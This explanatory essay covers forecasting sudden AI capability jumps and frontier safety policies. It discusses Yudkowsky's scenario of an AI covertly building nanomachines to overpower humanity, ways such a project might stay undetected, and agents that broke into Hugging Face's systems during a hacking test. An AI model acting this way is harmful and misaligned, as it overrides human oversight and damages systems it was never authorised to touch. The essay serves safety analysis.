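Researchers disagree about which measure to track because they disagree about the route to nanotechnology. In the letters that Baum presents, Drexler counted computational chemistry, organic synthesis, protein engineering and scanning probes as progress. He expected engineers to begin with molecular machines in a liquid, use them to gain some control over reactions, and then build better machines. The Nanofactory Collaboration went directly to diamond. If Drexler's route is right, protein design may be the best measure.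 If the collaboration's is right, a forecaster should watch the error rate of a probe on diamond, and the great improvement in protein design matters much less.

Even a smooth trend in a relevant skill can mislead a forecast. The National Research Council observed in 2006 that if the smallest detail in mass-produced chips halved about every five years, factories would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years. Starting from the 90 nanometres of the time, eight halvings give 0.35 nanometres, roughly the distance between atoms. But a chip factory that could print single atoms still could not build another chip factory. The trend measures only precision, and the threshold also depends on the range of parts a system can make.

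The amount of effort has varied too. Most of the work on diamond mechanosynthesis came from a small collaboration that seems to have ended in the early 2010s, so years without progress may only mean that few people were trying. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, written by a physicist, gives a guess that Drexler's machines are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. A large investment could make that guess obsolete, as DeepMind's investment did to forecasts about Go.

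Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds the same gap in forecasts about advanced AI. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, who expects that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. People have studied how capable such AIs might become, but almost nobody has estimated how hard particular technologies would be for them to develop. Epoch AI suggests defining one technology precisely, specifying the AIs' number, speed and equipment, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. Its researchers found only one public example, a study of energy production.

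Epoch AI also defends detailed engineering on paper with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Tsiolkovsky's work is good evidence that such analysis can establish what is possible, but nobody could have worked out from it that reaching space would take 41 years. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples and that the failures might look much worse.

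### Could an AI design the machines without warning?

Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology as his standard example of how an AI could defeat humanity. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines a very capable AI sending DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuading or paying someone to mix the proteins. The proteins form a simple factory, which builds better machines. He presents this as the least that such an AI could do, since it might find something more effective, so his argument does not depend on diamond or on any single design.

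He expects little warning because developers usually teach an AI a skill by letting it try and fail many times, and they could not run a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology. An AI that succeeded would have to apply what it had learned from other problems. Developers might therefore see improvements in chemistry, programming and planning without seeing a series of gradually better assemblers.

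In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replied that he expects slightly less impressive systems to come first, as in his general argument about precursors. By the time an AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he expects other AIs to have already transformed scientific research or killed people "in more boring ways". He also expects AI to approach a project this large as companies do, by learning many smaller tasks with quick feedback and combining them. People would do much of the work at first, and AIs would gradually take over.

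If Christiano is right, nanotechnology is a poor guide to when danger begins, because simpler dangers come first. This offers only limited comfort, because one of his two possibilities is that an earlier AI causes the catastrophe, which would be too late to warn anyone. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that AIs could seize power abruptly and that there may be no clear alarm beforehand. But he rejects the idea that AI would go from modest usefulness to inventing assemblers with nothing dramatic in between.

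Progress since 2022 fits his expectation so far. AI has changed protein research and can write working exploits, but no AI has designed an assembler. Yudkowsky also allows for useful AI before the final step, so this is only weak evidence against him. The evidence would be stronger if AIs began to shorten whole chemistry research projects, from the idea to the working device, but still could not design an assembler.

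### Experiments take time and leave traces

Many critics of Yudkowsky's scenario doubt that any AI could get the chemistry right by thinking alone. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that building self-replicating machines would need dedicated physical research in leading laboratories, which people run today. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, written by a physicist, adds that the equations of quantum chemistry are too hard to solve exactly for large systems, so scientists use approximations, and good ones can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. For example, the two simulations of the carbon tool conflict, and only an experiment could show which one to trust.

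AlphaFold 2 avoided solving the equations by learning from protein structures that experimenters had already worked out. No similar collection exists for reactions between mechanically positioned molecules. An AI would need to produce that data or find a design that uses only molecules whose behaviour it could already predict. Yudkowsky's supporters can reasonably answer that one such design would be enough, and that engineers build reliable machines without predicting the motion of every molecule. Nobody knows whether such a design exists for a complete assembler.

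How long a project takes depends more on how many experiments must be done in sequence than on the total number. A project with 500 rounds, each needing ten days of analysis and four days of laboratory work, would take about 19 years. If an AI did the analysis instantly, the project would take five and a half years. If the AI also chose experiments so well that the project needed only 100 rounds, it would take 13 months. An AI can therefore save a great deal of time, but the laboratory work sets a minimum until someone speeds that up too.

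Running many experiments at once would reduce the number of rounds. Suppose a simple factory needs 50 new parts and each design has a 5% chance of working. Trying one design per part would almost certainly fail. With 100 designs per part, the chance that every part has at least one that works is about 74%, assuming independent results. This would take 5,000 designs and a reliable way to tell which ones worked. The parts would also have to work together, and testing the combinations could take further rounds.

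All this would leave traces, such as orders for chemicals, hired laboratory time, unusual equipment and failed products. The physicist thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project if they looked. A commenter answered that an AI might accept a delay of months or even years if it could work unnoticed. Ordinary laboratories also order thousands of unfamiliar proteins, so investigators might see the project's orders without recognising their purpose. The need for experiments makes a jump within a few days much less plausible, but the traces give useful warning only if somebody knows what to look for.

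### A jump in design and a jump in machines

An AI's ability to design an assembler could jump with a single new model, or when researchers connect an existing model to a better simulator. People might not notice the jump, because the only certain test of a design is to build it. A jump in working machines would come later, after someone had made the parts and corrected mistakes in the design.

The time between them depends on the route. Companies already make DNA and proteins to order, so an AI that designed a protein-based machine might have samples within weeks. This is why Yudkowsky's scenario begins with proteins. A diamond factory would first need tools that no laboratory has, so the delay could last years, as it did between the first aeroplane and the first air forces.

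Different measurements would therefore give warning of each jump.

| Jump | What to measure | Sign that it is close |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Share of new molecular parts that work the first time | A high share, even for parts unlike any in nature |
| Design | Rounds of experiment needed for each new part | A fall from many rounds to one or two |
| Design | Predictions of reactions that laboratories have not yet run | Errors as small as those between repeated experiments |
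| Machines | Errors per placement | A steady fall towards the rate at which k would reach 1 |
| Machines | Share of its own parts a system can make from simple chemicals | Nearly all of them, with few parts supplied by people |
| Machines | Working copies made by each machine | An average rising towards 1 |

The last measurement would give the clearest warning because it is k itself, but it stays at zero until a machine can copy itself at least occasionally. The share of parts would start to rise earlier, but a share of 95% could still be far from finished, because the remaining 5% might include the hardest part to make.

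Researchers could begin measuring design ability now by running a contest like CASP for predicting the results of positioned reactions. If the winners improved steadily, forecasters would have the start of a curve for one of the skills needed to build an assembler. The main obstacle is that very few laboratories can carry out such reactions and observe the results.

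## Safety rules that assume gradual progress

Measurements are useful as a warning only if somebody acts on them before a dangerous ability arrives, and the leading AI developers have written policies for acting on them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. Most of the policies define levels of ability that would pose a severe risk, and the companies compare their models' test results with those levels. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company needs stronger protections, such as better security against theft of the model or monitoring that catches users planning an attack.

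Companies need time to build these protections, so they have to start before a model reaches the level. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its first policy, it promised to run tests often enough to "have notice before that threshold is reached". This works only if a model that looks safe in one test cannot become dangerous before the next.

### How wide the margin has to be

Suppose the length of the tasks a model can do doubles every d months, and its developer runs tests every t months. Between two tests, task length grows by a factor of:

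growth = 2^(t/d)

If task length doubles every four months, six months between tests allow 2.8-fold growth. A developer who considers a model dangerous once it can do 40-hour tasks would have to raise the alarm at 14 hours. If the protections take another s months to build, the alarm has to come earlier still:

alarm level = danger level / 2^((t + s)/d)

With three months of preparation, the alarm level falls to about 8 hours. The table shows how much growth different test intervals allow.

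| Time between tests | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every 0.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 13-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 181-fold |

In the last column, progress is five times as fast as in the first, perhaps because AI has automated much of AI research. Testing every five weeks would bring the growth between tests back to about 2.8-fold. But more frequent tests would not shorten the preparation, and growth would be 13-fold over three months of preparation alone.

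A developer who knows the growth rate can calculate a margin, but a sudden jump is harder to plan for because the developer would need to know its size beforehand to make the margin wide enough. If a model arrived seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did on Epoch AI's hacking index, a six-month interval would allow 9.5-fold growth instead of 2.8-fold.

Measurement error widens the margin further. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than five times the central estimate. Allowing for an error that large would lower the alarm level from 8 hours to an hour and a half. Opus 4.6 can already do 12-hour tasks, so every new model would set off the alarm, and the developer would learn nothing from it.

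### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind says its approach to AGI safety depends on gradual progress. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this assumption "approximate continuity". They expect general AI ability to rise fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, as computing power, research effort and data increase. Rohin Shah, the lead author, also argued in the 2021 discussions that jumps are rare.

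The assumption does not limit how fast AI improves in calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, research effort could grow so quickly that abilities increased sharply within weeks, and the assumption would still hold. Shah and colleagues expect that AI would speed up safety work too in that case. This would help more with designing protections than with steps that depend on other people, such as getting millions of users to install an update.

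If progress is continuous, a developer can prepare for the abilities it foresees over the next few increases in scale, rather than for every possible ability. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins, and that at some point adequate protection becomes too expensive. They can tolerate some surprises, provided that no single jump takes a model from complete failure at a task to reliable success, that surprises are rare, and that each one affects only a narrow ability. Real tasks require many abilities, so they expect a model that suddenly improves at one to still be limited by the others.

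Mythos Preview is a difficult case for this reasoning. On the Firefox test it usually succeeded where Opus 4.6 almost always failed, which is close to the kind of jump the reasoning rules out. The jump was also narrow, but this was little reassurance because building exploits was the part that earlier models had lacked. A narrow jump is reassuring only if the model still lacks something else it needs for an attack, and developers can check this only by testing each part of an attack separately.

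#### The evidence for continuity

Shah and colleagues begin with the history of technology, relying on the AI Impacts study. They argue that many people working towards a goal divide it into smaller problems, so a breakthrough on one problem either leaves the others holding up progress or adds only a little to the total. This is a good reason to expect few jumps in general ability equal to a century of progress at the earlier rate, but a jump equal to less than a year of progress can use up a safety margin.

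They also cite forecasts of average test scores. One study extended the trends through a tenfold increase in computing power and was wrong by up to 20 percentage points. Another predicted the average error rate on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power of the model it was forecasting. These results support the view that general ability improves gradually, but safety policies set levels for particular abilities. An error of 20 points could also matter a great deal if a developer forecast a 30% success rate on a hacking test and the model achieved 50%.

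Their evidence on particular tasks is more relevant. In the published work on emergent abilities, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where a model went from guessing to scoring more than 90% in one step. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 did so on a task that researchers had chosen because it was hard for language models. In both cases, training compute had increased by a factor of roughly ten or more, which is a larger step than developers usually take. However, the paper came out a year before Mythos Preview, and most of this evidence comes from academic tests. Shah and colleagues also concede that researchers may find a smooth measure for an ability only after the ability has surprised them.

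They take thresholds more seriously than any other argument for future jumps. For example, a certain level of coherent reasoning might make several new abilities possible at once. They reply that other technologies also have thresholds, yet have rarely jumped. This reply uses the historical base rate a second time, so it adds little independent evidence.

### What the current policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in hacking if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful weaknesses. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI requires protections before it releases a High model, and also during development for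 a Critical model.

OpenAI decides in advance which scores on automated tests would suggest that a model has reached a given capability level, and experts can investigate further when a model gets those scores. It starts work on protections once a model seems likely to reach a level. It will also test a version from partway through training if its forecasts suggest that the model could be dangerous before release. Early testing matters most when an ability arrives ahead of the forecast, but in that case the rule gives OpenAI no reason to test early.

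A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also disputes the levels themselves, calling the High level for hacking vague and the Critical level extremely high. The critic adds that AI might help human attackers enormously before it could automate their work.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the calculation above. It sets "alert thresholds" to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company can test more often or move these thresholds if fast progress uses up what it calls its safety buffer. In April 2026 it also added lower "tracked" levels for some risks.

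Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before the first public release of a new leading model. Later versions get another one only if they are materially more capable in a way that could undermine the case for release. Staff decide this by considering factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and they may also run shorter tests of dangerous abilities. Without these tests, they could easily miss a jump in hacking ability, since general measures hardly moved when Mythos Preview appeared. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the policy, welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

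Anthropic's earlier policy matched levels of ability with required protections. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is built around a safety roadmap and risk reports, and provides for outside review. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the greater transparency but notes that it still depends largely on what the company reports about itself. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, though it fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A risk report can explain doubts that a pass-or-fail result would hide, but it describes the models its authors knew about, so it may be little help with a new model whose abilities have jumped.

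Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, agree to match their scrutiny to the risk throughout a model's life. They must also consider the software that people may connect to the model and the computing power available when it runs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must complete the full risk process before releasing a model that poses large-scale risks, and again before a significant update. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, they must also define measurable levels of risk in advance, so that they cannot wait until release to decide what they will accept.

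A framework hosted by METR (2025) shows how a company could put the code into practice. It includes fixed points for running brief and full tests, safety margins, and estimates of when models will reach higher levels of risk. These closely match the quantities in the alarm-level formula, but the right margin depends on how large a jump the company thinks possible.

### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

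In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High on its scale of hacking ability. Six months later, tests of its unreleased Astra model gave much stronger results over a few days. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, the top level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

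OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently published weaknesses, and Astra found and used two previously unknown weaknesses while taking it. In separate trials, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox, the defence the Firefox test had left out, and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

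These results are strong evidence that Astra was dangerous, but they do not show how suddenly the ability arrived. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated High, a level that covers abilities from the first automated attacks to just short of Critical. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench also does not show how far its ability exceeded what the test can measure.

OpenAI acted before it was sure of the rating, so it had stricter controls in place 25 days before it confirmed it. But its doubt arose only once Astra existed, and the rules for a Critical model were not ready. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. It had also committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate protections. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework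 on 18 August.

That day, OpenAI disclosed a partial pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold, while smaller ones continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it rated Astra Critical.

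### Testing during training

Developers can shrink the margin by testing the versions they save during training. If task length doubles every four months, it grows only about 4% between weekly tests. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires a safety review before employees can use a model outside research, and another before public release. The company had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

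Frequent tests help only if they bring out what the model can do. A half-trained model may need further tuning before an ability shows. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what the model can do. Shah and colleagues add that someone outside the company could find a better way to use a model after its release, giving millions of users an ability that nobody had tested.

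Testing can itself also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer therefore needs some protections in place before it knows whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI now trains its leading models without access to the live internet and monitors what they do. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

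### Limited release

A developer can also release a powerful model only to a few trusted users. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI at first restricted Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a similar release in November. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown Firefox weaknesses that Mozilla rated highly severe. The model also helped build working exploits for 948 weaknesses in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Limited release gives defenders a chance to fix such weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model.

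The head start gained by limiting access may be short. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Cyber to all approved customers of its security programme within weeks, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Limiting access also does not protect against theft of the model, or against a model that acts without permission inside the company.

A release to a small group will also uncover fewer abilities that the developer has missed than a public one. Shah and colleagues value gradual public release because many users together are likely to find such abilities. Some developers may test less before a small release. Google DeepMind allows itself to skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the people responsible for approval accept the remaining risk.

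### Treating doubt as danger

OpenAI's "cannot rule out" reverses the usual burden of proof. The company does not wait for tests to show that a model is dangerous, but acts unless they show that it is safe. Suppose the protections cost C and would prevent harm H if the model is dangerous. They are worth the cost if the probability of danger, p, satisfies:

p > C / H

If the harm would be a hundred times the cost of precautions, a developer should take them whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. Ordinary tests can rarely show that the chance is lower than that, so a developer who followed this rule strictly would treat many harmless models as dangerous.

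This approach works well when a model comes close to a level, or when its tests have become too easy to show how capable it is. It works less well when nothing has raised a doubt, for example when nobody has thought to test the ability. Under its criteria, OpenAI fully tracks an ability only if it is measurable. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind lists molecular assemblers among the dangers they track.

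Each company also decides how much doubt justifies precautions, which cost money and take time. OpenAI's policy lets it relax its protections if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without similar ones, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, keeps its protections stronger than the competitor's, and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. One careless developer could therefore lead others to weaken their precautions.

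### A proposal to use perplexity

OpenAI wants developers to adopt common standards so that cautious companies are not at a disadvantage. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He called on developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed basing the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. The company described perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ and decided to publish its own progress on that measure.

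Gwern's question from 2021 is still unanswered for hacking. If all developers agreed on a common text and a way of scoring it, they could still use a shared perplexity threshold to decide when to stop and run more expensive tests. But the threshold would miss an ability that a model gained later through better tools while its perplexity stayed the same.

OpenAI suggests that passing the first threshold should depend on whether people can reliably monitor the model. This condition relies less on predicting which ability will come next, since a good monitor could catch a model misusing an ability nobody had forecast. But developers would have to test their monitors on existing models and then trust those monitors with a stronger one, so they would still be assuming the next model is not too different from the last.
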